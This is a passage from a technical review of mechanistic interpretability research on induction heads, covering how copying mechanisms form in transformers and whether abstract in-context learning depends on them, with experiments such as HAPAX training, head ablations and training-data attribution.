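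Olsson and colleagues found that removing induction heads had clear effects on the token-loss difference in small models with MLPs, while Yin and Steinhardt found none beyond chance in their smallest models. The results may differ because Olsson and colleagues froze the attention patterns and removed one head at a time, but no direct comparison has settled the question.

### Induction heads in a speech model

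*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to SpiritLM, a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 trained further on a mixture of text and speech. The model represents speech as a sequence of tokens, each covering 25 milliseconds of sound. Each prompt contained written sentences with their spoken versions, followed by a new written sentence for the model to speak. Another system transcribed the model's speech, and the researchers checked whether the words were right.

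A single example greatly improved performance, even when it shared no words with the new sentence. Pouw and colleagues then measured prefix matching separately for text and speech tokens and selected the fifty highest-scoring heads for each. Half the heads were the same in both groups.

Zeroing the outputs of either group caused a large drop in performance, which Pouw and colleagues describe as a complete loss of in-context learning. Removing only the 25 heads specific to speech reduced performance about as much as removing all fifty in the speech group, while removing the 25 specific to text had a smaller effect. Removing fifty random heads had little effect, and removing fifty heads that attended strongly to *other* earlier tokens improved performance slightly.

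The difference between speech and text heads suggests that copying sounds is important for this task. Even sentences with no words in common share short sounds, so exact matching can still find many repeats. The model also did better when a sentence shared words with the example, but not when the two shared only similar meanings.

However, Pouw and colleagues did not control for function vector heads, which might matter when a prompt shows a model what to do with a written sentence. They also used zero ablation and tested the altered model on prompts with examples. Some of the loss could therefore reflect general damage to speech production, although the results from ablating random heads make this less likely.

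### Removing the right heads

In most of these studies, researchers chose which heads to remove by scoring them on exact copying, so the results are hard to apply to more abstract matching. A head that matched only syntactic categories would probably score low and stay in the model. If few-shot accuracy then held up, that would not be evidence against category matching. Researchers would remove a head that matched both tokens and categories, but they might wrongly attribute the whole drop in accuracy to the loss of exact copying.

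Crosbie and Shutova came closest to testing which kind of matching their heads used. They blocked part of the high-scoring heads' attention instead of removing the heads. In the word-pair tasks, these heads could not attend from a token to any token that had followed another member of its category. For example, they could not attend from a fruit to the animals that had followed earlier fruits. Blocking 3 per cent of heads in this way reduced Llama's accuracy on the two-label task from 99.4 to 82.2 per cent, while removing them completely reduced it to 69.4 per cent. In InternLM, blocking reduced accuracy more than complete removal did.

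They took this as evidence for fuzzy matching, and showed a head that attended from the end of "grape" to words that had followed other fruits. But the blocking also covered colons, line breaks and labels. An exact-matching head would also attend from the last colon to the labels after earlier colons, and the blocking prevented this. In the letter tasks, they blocked only attention of this exact-matching kind, and Llama's accuracy on repetition still fell from 91.3 to 58.7 per cent. The drop on word pairs therefore doesn't show that matching fruits to fruits mattered. Even if it did, fruits and furniture are both nouns, so a head that matched by syntactic category could not have distinguished them.

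The useful abstraction may also happen in an earlier head. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* examines sequences in which the same token has different successors in different hidden contexts. Some heads match tokens by context, and removing one of them made a later induction head attend much less to the successors from the right context. Removing these heads also reduced the models' accuracy far more than removing random heads. Selecting heads only for exact copying could miss these context-matching heads, and freezing attention patterns would hide their effect on the induction head.

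Function vector scores avoid the bias towards exact copying because they depend on what a head contributes, not on where it attends. But they have a different bias, because they average a head's output over many prompts, which blurs anything specific to one prompt. A category-matching head that retrieved a particular noun each time might therefore score poorly on both tests. To find such heads, researchers would have to score heads on category matching itself, then remove the high-scoring ones while keeping the strongest exact-copying and function vector heads. Feucht and colleagues have done something similar for heads that copy whole words.

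## What happens when training is altered to help or hinder copying

Researchers have to change how a model is trained to find out what it needs to develop in-context learning. They make copying easier or harder to learn and see which other abilities change. Suppressing copying should delay or prevent more abstract in-context learning if that ability develops from exact copying.

### Making induction possible in one layer

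Induction normally takes two layers because the key at each position has to contain a record of the previous token. Olsson and colleagues removed this requirement with what they called smeared keys. They mixed each key with the one before it:

*k*′(*j*) = σ(α) · *k*(*j*) + (1 − σ(α)) · *k*(*j* − 1)

Here *k*(*j*) is the key that a head would ordinarily compute at position *j*. Each head learns its own number α, and the function σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1.

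We can return to the text "this dog ran that cat slept this" and assume that the final "this" gives a score of 4 to the key of an identical token and 0 to any other. If σ(α) is 0.1, "dog" scores 3.6, because nine tenths of its key comes from the "this" before it, and each "this" scores only 0.4. The head still copies from the position of "dog", so a single head can now both find the earlier "this" and copy the token after it. If σ(α) were 0.5, "dog" and both copies of "this" would score 2, so the head has to learn a low σ(α).

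With smeared keys, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, which they never do with ordinary keys, and models with two or more layers acquired it earlier than usual. These results fit the hypothesis that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, which predicts that one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the phase change and that deeper models might go through it sooner. If the heads were one mechanism among several, only part of the improvement should have come early.

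Olsson and colleagues rated this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones. They concluded that induction is the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, and that larger models could well use others too. They measured the gain by the token-loss difference, which copying directly improves, so the experiment provides little evidence about few-shot tasks whose answers aren't in the prompt.

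Smearing moves everything in a key to the next position, including any component that marks the token as a determiner. This makes both exact matching and category matching easier, so the earlier gain could come from either or both.

### Removing the reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, took the opposite approach and trained models so that exact copying brought almost no benefit. They named their method HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

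They settled on this method after more direct ones had failed. Training still produced copying as long as it improved the model's predictions. When they penalised heads for the attention pattern typical of induction, the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position instead. When they reset any head whose prefix-matching score passed 0.3 in a 160-million-parameter model, the model ended up with three times as many induction heads as usual.

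HAPAX changes which predictions count toward the loss, without changing the text or the architecture. When a pair of adjacent tokens has already occurred in the same text, HAPAX leaves the second token of the repeated pair out of the loss but keeps it in the input. The table shows this rule applied to the end of "this dog ran that cat slept this dog barked every dog".

| Token | Token before it | Counts towards the loss? | Prediction from exact matching |
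|---|---|---|---|
| this | slept | yes | none |
| dog | this | no | dog |
| barked | dog | yes | ran |
| every | barked | yes | none |
| dog | every | yes | none |

The rule removes the reward for copying and also penalizes it. "Barked" counts because "dog barked" is new, so an exact-matching head must be wrong there. The same is true at every position that counts: if the previous token has occurred before, the right answer is never one of the tokens that followed it. A HAPAX model therefore learns to avoid copying.

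In the last row, "every dog" is a new pair, so it counts toward the loss. A head that treated "every" as a repeat of "this" and "that" would promote "dog" and "cat". HAPAX therefore suppresses exact matching but still rewards this form of category matching.

Şahin and colleagues trained an ordinary model and a HAPAX model, each with one billion parameters, on the same 41.7 billion tokens. The rule excluded 13.2 billion of them, or 31.7 per cent, which roughly indicates how much ordinary text a model can predict by copying.

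### How far copying fell

In a test of copying, the models saw 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 again, and had to predict the 25th. The HAPAX model's accuracy was 66 per cent lower than the ordinary model's at the end of training. It was also worse at repeating natural text, and at all but one of the extractive tasks on which the two models differed significantly. When asked to pick the first of three words, the ordinary model was right 95 per cent of the time and the HAPAX model 19 per cent.

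Excluding nearly a third of the tokens might have harmed the model by giving it less to learn from. To check this, Şahin and colleagues trained a third model for 5,000 steps with the same number of positions excluded at random. It repeated random tokens correctly 93.5 per cent of the time, against 93.7 per cent for the ordinary model and 13.3 per cent for HAPAX at the same step. Its loss on ordinary text was 2.70, close to the ordinary model's 2.67, while HAPAX's was 3.76. The choice of positions, rather than their number, therefore explains why HAPAX was so much worse both at copying and at predicting ordinary text.

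In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80 per cent at some point, and their scores rose suddenly. In the HAPAX model, only one head passed 80 per cent, and it took about 1,800 steps.

### What the model could still do

The main test used 34 abstractive tasks with five examples each, including translating words, naming a country's capital and putting verbs into the past tense. The HAPAX model averaged 19.5 per cent across the tasks and the ordinary model 20.6. HAPAX did better on 13 of the 22 tasks with a statistically significant difference.

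Some of these tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears among the examples, where a model can copy it. Şahin and colleagues therefore reran the tests using only examples whose answers differed from the right one. The ordinary model's average fell to 15.1 per cent and the HAPAX model's rose to 22.1 per cent. HAPAX now did better on 26 of the 28 tasks where the two models differed significantly.

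The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column is for a stricter variant of HAPAX.

| Task | Ordinary | HAPAX | Stricter HAPAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 abstractive tasks | 20.6 | 19.5 | 10.9 |
| All 34, answer kept out of the examples | 15.1 | 22.1 | 12.8 |
| Present to past tense | 55.3 | 78.2 | 38.9 |
| Singular to plural | 63.9 | 76.6 | 23.4 |
| Country to capital | 29.6 | 42.3 | 29.1 |
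| Sentiment of a review | 64.6 | 17.4 | 0.0 |
| Sentiment, answer kept out of the examples | 2.7 | 36.8 | 0.0 |

The score of 26 out of 28 probably makes HAPAX look better than it is. Sentiment tasks have only two labels, so if the right answer is "positive" and the examples can't contain it, all five examples must be labelled "negative". A model that learns from those examples will answer "negative", while a model that avoids repetition is more likely to be right. That would also explain why the HAPAX model's average went up when the prompts became less informative.

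Tasks in which every item has its own answer are better evidence, because keeping the right answer out of the examples barely changes them. The HAPAX model clearly beat the ordinary model on past tenses, plurals and capitals. Avoiding mistaken repeats of earlier answers may have helped it there too, but it still had to produce the right word, which it couldn't have copied. Both models were weak on other tasks. On the eight translation tasks, HAPAX averaged 6.1 per cent and the ordinary model 4.3 per cent, which is too low to show much about translation.

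Abstractive ability also appeared at about the same time in the ordinary and HAPAX models. In two further pairs of runs, the ordinary models' token-loss difference peaked at step 1,600, after about 3.4 billion tokens. Accuracy on abstractive tasks whose examples left out the answer stayed below 3 per cent until step 3,000 in both kinds of model, then rose. If learning these tasks first required strong induction heads, the HAPAX models should have fallen behind.

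The main comparison uses one training run per model. The two further pairs differed in hardware and numerical precision as well as random seed, but gave similar results. Eight or nine heads passed the 80 per cent mark in the ordinary models, compared with one or two in the HAPAX models. A pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters also followed the pattern, with HAPAX scoring 25.2 per cent on the abstractive tasks and the ordinary model 23.0.

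### The token-loss difference without the copying

In the ordinary model, the token-loss difference jumped early in training, as Olsson and colleagues had found. In the HAPAX model it stayed near zero and then turned negative, meaning the model predicted the 500th token worse than the 50th. A model that avoids repetition would be expected to do this, because tokens later in a text are more likely to be repeats.

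Şahin and colleagues then recomputed the measure using only texts in which copying could predict neither of the two tokens. The jump disappeared from the ordinary model, and the two models became statistically indistinguishable. On these texts, predictions improved gradually with training.

If the sudden rise in the token-loss difference comes from copying, making copying easier, as smeared keys do, should make the rise happen earlier. The smeared-key experiment is therefore still good evidence that induction heads cause the jump, but it isn't evidence that other kinds of in-context learning depend on them. Applying the same restriction to the measure in one-layer models with smeared keys would show whether those models gained anything besides copying.

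### The matching that survived

HAPAX did not remove prefix matching altogether. Besides the one strong head, several others still attended to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. But six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores made repetition less likely by lowering the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model.

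Induction heads need a record of the previous token, which is also useful for other tasks, such as piecing together words that span several tokens. Once the record exists, later heads can use it. To test this, Şahin and colleagues took the output of an early layer that contained a previous-token head and fed it into an untrained model. The model's highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most were also among the five strongest in the ordinary model at the end of its training, and two of them were among the top three in the HAPAX model, which had started from the same random weights. The increase is small, but it suggests that some heads, by chance, tend towards matching even before training.

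The HAPAX model also developed function vector heads and heads that copy whole words or concepts, and removing the function vector heads still reduced abstractive accuracy. But the ordinary model depended more on previous-token heads. Removing the two strongest brought its accuracy close to zero, while the HAPAX model's accuracy fell less. Şahin and colleagues take this to mean that HAPAX spreads in-context learning over more parts of the model. The result also means that an ordinary model can come to depend on parts of the induction circuit for abilities that another model learns with less reliance on those parts.

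### The stricter variant

A model could still practise copying on near-repeats, such as "National" with and without a leading space, which are different tokens. The stricter variant therefore also excluded a token if a similar pair had occurred earlier. Two pairs counted as similar if the embedding of each token in one had a cosine similarity above 0.3 to that of its counterpart in the other. On average, a token's four nearest neighbours passed this threshold. This variant excluded 52.5 per cent of the training tokens.

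The stricter variant's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 89 per cent lower than the ordinary model's, and its average score on abstractive tasks was about half as high. When the answers were kept out of the examples, it still did better than the ordinary model on 16 of the 26 tasks where the two differed significantly. It did much worse on plurals and past tenses, and better on translation and opposites.

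The fall in the variant's scores could mean that abstractive ability depends partly on matching similar tokens. But the variant also discarded more than half of the training signal, and the random-exclusion control covers only the 31.7 per cent that the standard method left out, so we can't tell from the fall whether such matching matters. Şahin and colleagues treat the variant as a stress test.

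### Adding practice at copying

If copying supports other kinds of in-context learning, extra practice at copying during training might improve them. Wang and Murfet (2026), cited by Şahin and colleagues, sped up, delayed or prevented the formation of induction heads in a model with three million parameters by giving some tokens more weight during training. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) asked whether encouraging copying would benefit larger models.

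Researchers added short exercises to ordinary training text. Each exercise was 20 random tokens, a separator and the same 20 tokens again. A second version repeated the tokens in reverse order, and a third mixed the two. At the start of training, an exercise came before a natural text half the time, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. All models of a given size used the same amount of computation, so the exercises replaced some of the natural text.

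In models with 0.13 and 0.5 billion parameters, the exercises produced slightly more induction heads, and these appeared two or three layers lower. At one billion parameters, the effect reversed. Among the strongest heads in each layer, 12 showed some induction behaviour in the model trained only on natural text, compared with 6 in the model with forward exercises. The natural-text model also had higher early peaks. Sabry and Belz say that the exercises reliably increased induction activity, but their measurements don't support this for the largest model.

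The exercises also did not reliably improve few-shot accuracy. Results on 14 standard benchmarks were nearly the same. At the largest size, the best model trained with exercises scored 24.3 per cent and the model trained on natural text alone scored 24.2 per cent. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing one from a list, natural text alone was clearly better at that size. Training on natural text alone also gave better predictions of ordinary text at every size, although the gap in perplexity narrowed from at least 4 points in the smallest models to 0.8 in the largest.

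Sabry and Belz then removed the heads with the highest induction scores in each layer. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy on the 19 simpler tasks. The figures in brackets show the change from removing the same number of random heads.

| Training text | 0.13 billion parameters | 0.5 billion parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6 (+17.0) | −14.6 (−4.2) | −19.5 (−4.0) |
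| With forward exercises | −4.9 (+7.3) | −10.3 (+3.8) | −14.5 (−2.6) |
| With reversed exercises | −5.3 (+5.3) | −8.3 (−1.2) | −12.9 (+0.7) |
| With mixed exercises | −19.2 (0.0) | −12.5 (0.0) | −8.7 (−4.0) |

The models trained only on natural text lost the most at every size. Sabry and Belz conclude that training can make a mechanism more visible without making the model depend on it, perhaps because the exercises create several heads that can replace one another.

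The figures for the smallest model are noisy, since removing random heads improved that model by 17 per cent. The method also removes at least one head from every layer, even if the layer has no induction head. The largest models have 30 layers, so by Sabry and Belz's count, more than half of the heads they removed from the natural-text model had no induction behaviour. The share was even larger for the model with forward exercises, which may have lost less simply because the ablation removed fewer real induction heads.

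Still, there is no sign that more practice at exact copying leads to better in-context learning. But random tokens have no categories or meanings, so practice on them could only make a head better at matching identical tokens. Exercises that repeated a grammatical pattern with different words would be a more relevant test of category matching.

### Copying the heads themselves

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* examines models that reuse layers, which may produce more induction heads. The researchers grew one three-billion-parameter model from four layers to 36 by repeatedly duplicating four layers from the middle. The copies began with identical weights and then trained separately. A looped model had 28 different layers and ran eight of them twice, for a total of 36. The researchers compared both with a standard 36-layer model trained on the same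 100 billion tokens.

The twelve strongest induction heads in the finished grown model can be traced back through each duplication to four heads in the original four layers. Ten of the twelve came from two heads in the third layer that were already strong before the first duplication.

The grown and looped models were worse than the standard one at the start of a text but gained more from context as the text continued. The grown model overtook the standard one after about 1,000 tokens. Given eight examples, it also scored about 7 percentage points higher on a set of school mathematics problems. It finished training with higher prefix-matching scores and lower function vector scores than the standard model, yet it did better on few-shot tasks.

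That fits the idea that more induction helps, but growing a model changes much more than its induction heads. In a separate experiment, small models had to learn from context which of two labels belonged to a type of handwritten character. The grown and looped models learned this sooner than a standard twelve-layer model, but so did a standard four-layer model. Starting with few layers may therefore be enough to explain why the grown and looped models learned sooner.

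The family trees are more informative about where abstract mechanisms come from. Six of the twelve strongest function vector heads in the grown model came from two heads in the original fourth layer, while most of the strong induction heads came from two heads in the third. The largest families of the two kinds were therefore separate, but this doesn't rule out a connection, because the fourth-layer ancestors may have had some induction behaviour early on.

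### Moving copying out of the network

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, gave the model a separate component for copying. Besides making the standard prediction, their models compare the last vector in the residual stream with the ones at earlier positions and assign each position a share of attention. The copying component then gives every token the total share of the positions where it occurs. The final probability of a token *v* is

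*P*(*v*) = (1 − λ) · *P*₁(*v*) + λ · *P*₂(*v*)

where *P*₁ is the standard prediction, *P*₂ is the copying component's, and the model sets λ afresh at each position according to whether copying seems useful. Suppose two earlier occurrences of "dog" receive shares of 0.5 and 0.3, and the standard prediction gives "dog" 0.1. If λ is 0.25, the final probability is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.275.

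Godey and Artzi trained models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They looked for induction heads in the largest models by repeating a sequence of 64 random tokens once and counting any head that scored above 0.3. The models with the extra component had 4 induction heads, while comparable standard models had 13 to 15, but the models with the extra component were better at copying. When 1,024 random tokens were repeated once, the standard model with full attention did worse than random guessing, and the matching model with the extra component was almost perfect.

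Average accuracy on seven general benchmarks, with no examples in the prompt, rose by 0.4 to 0.9 points. The largest gains were on a test in which the answer often appears earlier in the passage. After further training on instructions, the average score on tests of mathematics, programming and instruction following rose by 1.2 to 5.1 points. The models also got better at predicting tokens they did not copy.

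The gains seem to come mainly from better training, rather than from having fewer induction heads and more heads free for abstract work. In a standard model, the final matrix compresses the training signal for tens of thousands of possible tokens into a much shorter vector, losing over 99 per cent of it. The copying component gives the signal a second path back into the network. Two controls support this explanation. When Godey and Artzi stopped the copying component from sending training signals back into the rest of the network, most of the benefit disappeared. Models that read single bytes, with a vocabulary of only 257, did not improve at all.

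The models show that a network can do well with a third of the usual number of induction heads. But these models copied more, so they aren't evidence that a network can do without copying. Godey and Artzi did not test whether the remaining heads had become more abstract.

### Does abstract matching grow out of exact copying?

Exact copying could be a stage that every model must pass through, a common but optional stage, or a separate ability that happens to develop early. Yin and Steinhardt's observation that many function vector heads start out as induction heads is compatible with the first two possibilities. In HAPAX, a model with one strong induction head and little ability to copy learned abstractive tasks on about the same schedule as an ordinary model. This counts against the first possibility, because it shows that those tasks don't require the sudden appearance of many strong copying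 heads.

HAPAX does not show that ordinary models develop in the same way. In ordinary training, induction heads form early because they greatly reduce the loss, and training may then adapt some of them for other purposes because they already exist. When copying is not rewarded, training may produce the same ability in another way. To learn how ordinary models develop it, researchers would have to follow individual heads through training and intervene on them before they change.

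Another possibility is that abstract mechanisms develop from the matching step of induction rather than the copying step. HAPAX reversed what many matching heads did with the tokens they found, but it left previous-token heads and some prefix matching in place. A head that finds the right position can later learn to take something other than the token's identity from it. To rule this out, researchers would need a model that never learned to match, and the failed attempts to penalise or reset induction heads suggest that such a model would be hard to train.

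The abstractive tasks provide weak evidence about category matching. A model that sees five countries with their capitals can recall a sixth capital without treating one word as a repeat of another just because both are nouns. None of these training experiments measured whether heads match by syntactic category, so even a perfect score would not have shown whether they do.

HAPAX models would still be a good place to look for heads that match by category. Their training discourages exact matching but still rewards a head that, at "every", attends to the word after an earlier "this". Even the stricter variant excludes only pairs of tokens with similar embeddings, and it counts just four neighbours per token, a tiny part of a category as large as nouns. If heads that match by category appeared in these models as early and as strongly as in ordinary ones, category matching would not depend on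 exact copying. If they appeared only in ordinary models, that would be the best evidence so far that category matching develops from exact copying.

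## What in the training text produces induction heads and in-context learning

HAPAX changed which tokens counted towards the loss but not the training text. Other researchers have changed the text or traced a model's abilities to particular passages. If induction heads form because copying lowers the loss on repeated text, the amount and kind of repetition should determine whether they form. If syntactic categories also matter, text whose words fall into categories should have a separate effect.

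### Clusters and rare items

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) started this line of work, using handwritten characters instead of words. In each training sequence, a 12-layer transformer received eight images of characters, each followed by a numerical label, and had to predict the label of a ninth. A character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise it. If the ninth character had appeared earlier in the sequence, the model could instead look up its label there. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character appeared three times among the first eight images, while in the other sequences the researchers drew the characters at random.

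Two tests distinguished looking labels up from memorising them. One used new characters with freshly assigned labels, so the model could find the answer only in the sequence. The other used familiar characters that didn't appear earlier in the sequence, so the model had to remember their labels from training. A larger share of bursty sequences in training made the model better at looking labels up and worse at remembering them. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effect. When trained on the same data, recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, did not learn to look labels up.

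Natural language is bursty, so a name that appears once in an article tends to appear again. It is also Zipfian, meaning that a few words are very common and most are rare. When Chan and colleagues made some characters much more common than others, the model got worse at looking up labels in its context (in-context learning) and better at remembering the labels of common characters. With about as much skew as natural languages have, it could do both.

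The look-up task resembles induction, with an image as [A] and its label as [B], but Chan and colleagues did not look for induction heads. They found that models looked labels up more when the drawings of each character varied, so that matching images were rarely identical. This may reflect fuzzy matching by the transformer, but a separate network encoded each image first and may already have removed the differences between drawings.

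*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) argues that correlations in the training data imply some in-context learning whatever the architecture. The failure of the recurrent networks is compatible with this, because a model has to use the context to predict such data well, but training may not make every kind of network predict it well.

### When the heads form

Aoyama and colleagues studied when induction heads form in models trained on ordinary text. They trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, varying the batch size *B* (the number of sequences the model processes before each weight update) and the context size *C* (the number of tokens in a sequence). They fitted three straight lines to the curve of the highest prefix-matching score and took the first corner, where the score starts to climb, as the moment of emergence.

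With six Pythia models added, they had 35 models in all. The number of updates before the heads emerged was roughly

*U* = *e*^13.26 / (*B*^0.37 · *C*^0.62)

For a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens, before the heads emerge. With larger batches, the heads form after fewer updates but more text. A batch of 128 takes about 1,300 updates, each using eight times as much text, for a total of about 170 million tokens.

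The predicted and observed numbers of tokens correlated at .986. Model size had no detectable effect between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. This agrees with Olsson and colleagues' observation that the phase change came at about the same time in models of very different sizes.

The formula is less exact than the correlation suggests, because the models span such a wide range that errors of a factor of two barely lower the correlation. For Pythia's batch of 1,024 and context of 2,048, the formula gives about 390 updates, whereas Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads at around step 1,000. Part of that gap is probably because the formula marks the start of the rise rather than a later point. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to four fifths of the models at a time, it explained between 77 and 93 per cent of the variation in the rest.

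The formula also applies only if induction heads form, and none formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. Short sequences contain few repeats, so Aoyama and colleagues tested repetition separately by choosing natural passages with or without a repeated pair of adjacent tokens. When a larger share of passages had repeats, the score rose faster and higher, but it did not start rising earlier. No induction heads formed when only 30 per cent of passages had a repeat.

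### How often tokens repeat, and how reliably

Aoyama and colleagues defined two measures that are finer than a count of passages with repeats. Frequency is the share of tokens in a sequence that have already occurred in it, so it measures how often an induction head could find a match. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens whose next token also followed an earlier occurrence, so it measures how often copying would give the right answer.

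Their example is the ten-token sequence A B C D E F A B E F. The last four tokens are repeats:

| Repeated token | What came after it the first time | What comes after it now | Same pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | B | yes |
| B | C | E | no |
| E | F | F | yes |
| F | A | nothing | no |

Four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four complete a pair that has occurred before, so the reliability is 0.5. The final F counts as a failure because the sequence ends there.

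To vary the two measures independently, Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text from a table of how often English tokens follow one another. Each sequence had 64 tokens. The first half contained no repeats, and the second half had the chosen frequency and reliability. They trained 60 two-layer models on different combinations and fitted a boundary to the results:

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

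On this line, the fitted model predicts that the strongest head will have a prefix-matching score of 0.5.

| Frequency | Reliability needed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 |

Scores fall gradually below the line. At a frequency of 0.1, for example, heads still formed at a reliability of 0.3 but not at 0.2.

Reliability mattered more than frequency. Heads formed when the frequency was 0.1 and the reliability 0.9, but not when the values were reversed. In both cases, 9 per cent of tokens in the second half complete a repeated pair, but with a reliability of 0.1, a head that copies will be wrong nine times out of ten.

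The boundary does not hold for real text. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used for their main experiments, sequences of 64 tokens have an average frequency of 0.17 and an average reliability of 0.07. At that frequency, the formula requires a reliability of about 0.30, yet models trained on this text with a context of 64 formed induction heads.

The averages probably don't reflect the repeats that matter. The standard deviation of reliability across sequences was larger than the mean. Reliability presumably varies between tokens too, since the first part of a surname is nearly always followed by the same ending, while "the" can come before almost anything. Every token in the artificial text had the same reliability, but in real text a head could learn from the minority of repeats that are reliable. The formula is therefore stronger evidence that both measures matter than of how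 much repetition is needed in English.

### The passages that matter most

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) looked for that minority directly, using influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training sample had counted slightly more. Influence functions usually estimate the effect on a model's overall predictions, but this paper estimated the effect on individual induction heads in four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters.

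The samples that most helped the heads form were highly repetitive. They included XML, LaTeX, computer code and database records, as well as meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". To check the estimates, the researchers repeated part of the training with changed data. Leaving out the most influential samples, at most 10 per cent of the total, delayed or held back the heads' formation. Duplicating those samples made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with randomly chosen samples had little effect.

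However, no particular set of passages was essential. The heads eventually reached similar scores with or without the influential samples. Their scores kept rising even when the researchers ignored 95 per cent of the samples during the period when heads normally form. The influential samples were also spread evenly over training, so a sudden change in the text doesn't explain why the heads appeared suddenly.

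The earlier the heads formed, the earlier the token-loss difference rose. Chen, Luo and Pan call this direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. The experiment shows that repetitive text affects both the heads and the token-loss difference. It is weaker evidence that the text affects the difference through the heads, because the same text could have trained other mechanisms that also make later tokens easier to predict. The researchers acknowledge that a hidden common cause is possible. The comparison did not include few-shot accuracy, which depends less on copying.

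### Languages with and without categories

XML and random strings can produce induction heads without any grammar, but grammar might still help. Aoyama and colleagues tested this in the artificial languages of 10,000 meaningless tokens. They constructed nine languages that differed in three properties:

- Local dependency: the current token affects which token is likely to come next.
- Categories: tokens in the same group have similar next-token distributions. In languages without categories, tokens are no more similar within a group than between groups.
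- The overall distribution of tokens: uniform, Gaussian or Zipfian.

A language without local dependency cannot have categories in this sense, because all its tokens have the same next-token distribution. The researchers again set the frequency and reliability of the second half of each sequence. The table shows which languages produced induction heads, as measured by the prefix-matching score.

| Frequency and reliability | No local dependency | Local dependency only | Local dependency and categories |
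|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | none | none | none |
| 0.1 and 0.3 | none | none | Zipfian only |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | none | all three | all three |

Categories made a difference only near the boundary between the levels of repetition that produced induction heads and those that didn't. Induction heads didn't form when repetition was scarce and unreliable, even with categories, and they formed without categories when repetition was plentiful. At a repetition frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, only the Zipfian language with both local dependency and categories produced induction heads.

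Two details make this result more convincing. The Zipfian languages with and without categories were about equally predictable, with an average uncertainty about the next token of 6.21 and 6.20 bits, so the language with categories was not simply easier. The language with categories was also the only one to succeed at this setting when Aoyama and colleagues used other measures, such as how much a head raised the correct token's logit. However, the evidence for the effect of categories comes from only one setting, and the researchers report repeated training runs only for their experiments on natural text.

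The other measures did give different results for languages without local dependency. At the highest level of repetition, models trained on these languages completed repeated pairs well even though no head had a high prefix-matching score. Aoyama and colleagues could not explain this, but suggest that these models may have a different mechanism for induction.

The prefix-matching score measures only exact matching, so the result shows that categories in the training text can help exact-matching heads to form. It does not show whether these heads also match categories, since a head that did both could score highly.

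Training on these languages also put little pressure on heads to match by category. The imposed repeats used identical pairs, so they rewarded exact copying. Each token kept the same typical successors throughout training, so the model could store each category's patterns in its weights, as it can with English grammar.

One possible reason categories helped is that tokens with similar successors acquire similar vectors, so a head that learns to match some tokens also partly matches others with similar vectors. The head could match loosely at first and exactly later. Another possible reason is that categories help a model learn which tokens usually follow which, a stage that normally comes before induction heads. Only the first explanation involves anything like category matching. To distinguish between them, researchers could measure during training how much each head attends to tokens that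 followed *other* members of the current token's category.

### Training on categories alone

*What Survives the Reset* also tests a more extreme case, a model trained on English text with every word replaced by its part-of-speech tag. "This dog ran", for example, becomes "determiner, singular noun, past-tense verb". The researchers then discarded the embeddings and the final matrix, which were specific to the tags, and continued training on ordinary English.

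The model had formed induction heads while training on tags, and it kept using them for English. In three more runs with different random seeds, four induction heads appeared in the same places every time, and these were the ones that had formed on the tags. The model's perplexity was at most 17 per cent lower than that of a model starting from scratch. This advantage disappeared once the other model had formed its own induction heads and both had trained on 100 million words.

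When a model's input is part-of-speech tags, a head that matches identical tokens is also matching syntactic categories. For example, such a head attends from one determiner tag to whatever followed an earlier determiner tag. When the model later received English text, the same heads matched identical words. The order of categories in English is therefore repetitive enough to produce an induction circuit, and the circuit works on both tags and words.

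However, the researchers supplied the categories, which an ordinary model would have to learn from words. No one tested whether the heads still matched any categories after the switch to English.

The benefit of earlier training seems to come mainly from the circuit itself. The researchers wrote an induction circuit by hand into an otherwise random model. They based it on measurements from a model trained on English but copied none of that model's weights. After training on 30 million words, the hand-built model had a perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for a model that began with all the English-trained layers and 88.4 for one that began with random weights.

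Training on a language of matching brackets produced no induction heads, even though its 128 tokens repeat constantly. A possible explanation is that brackets of different types can open and close in many orders, so what followed a bracket last time is a poor guide to what will follow it now. The researchers did not measure how reliable a guide it is.

### Phrases that share a template

An earlier part of a text can help predict a later one even without exact repetition. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proposed that few-shot learning comes from parallel structures, which are pairs of phrases in the same text that follow a similar template. Ordinary text rarely contains lists of worked examples, but it often contains pairs such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "infant mortality in 2013". Learning to use the first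 phrase to predict the end of the second is similar to learning a few-shot task.

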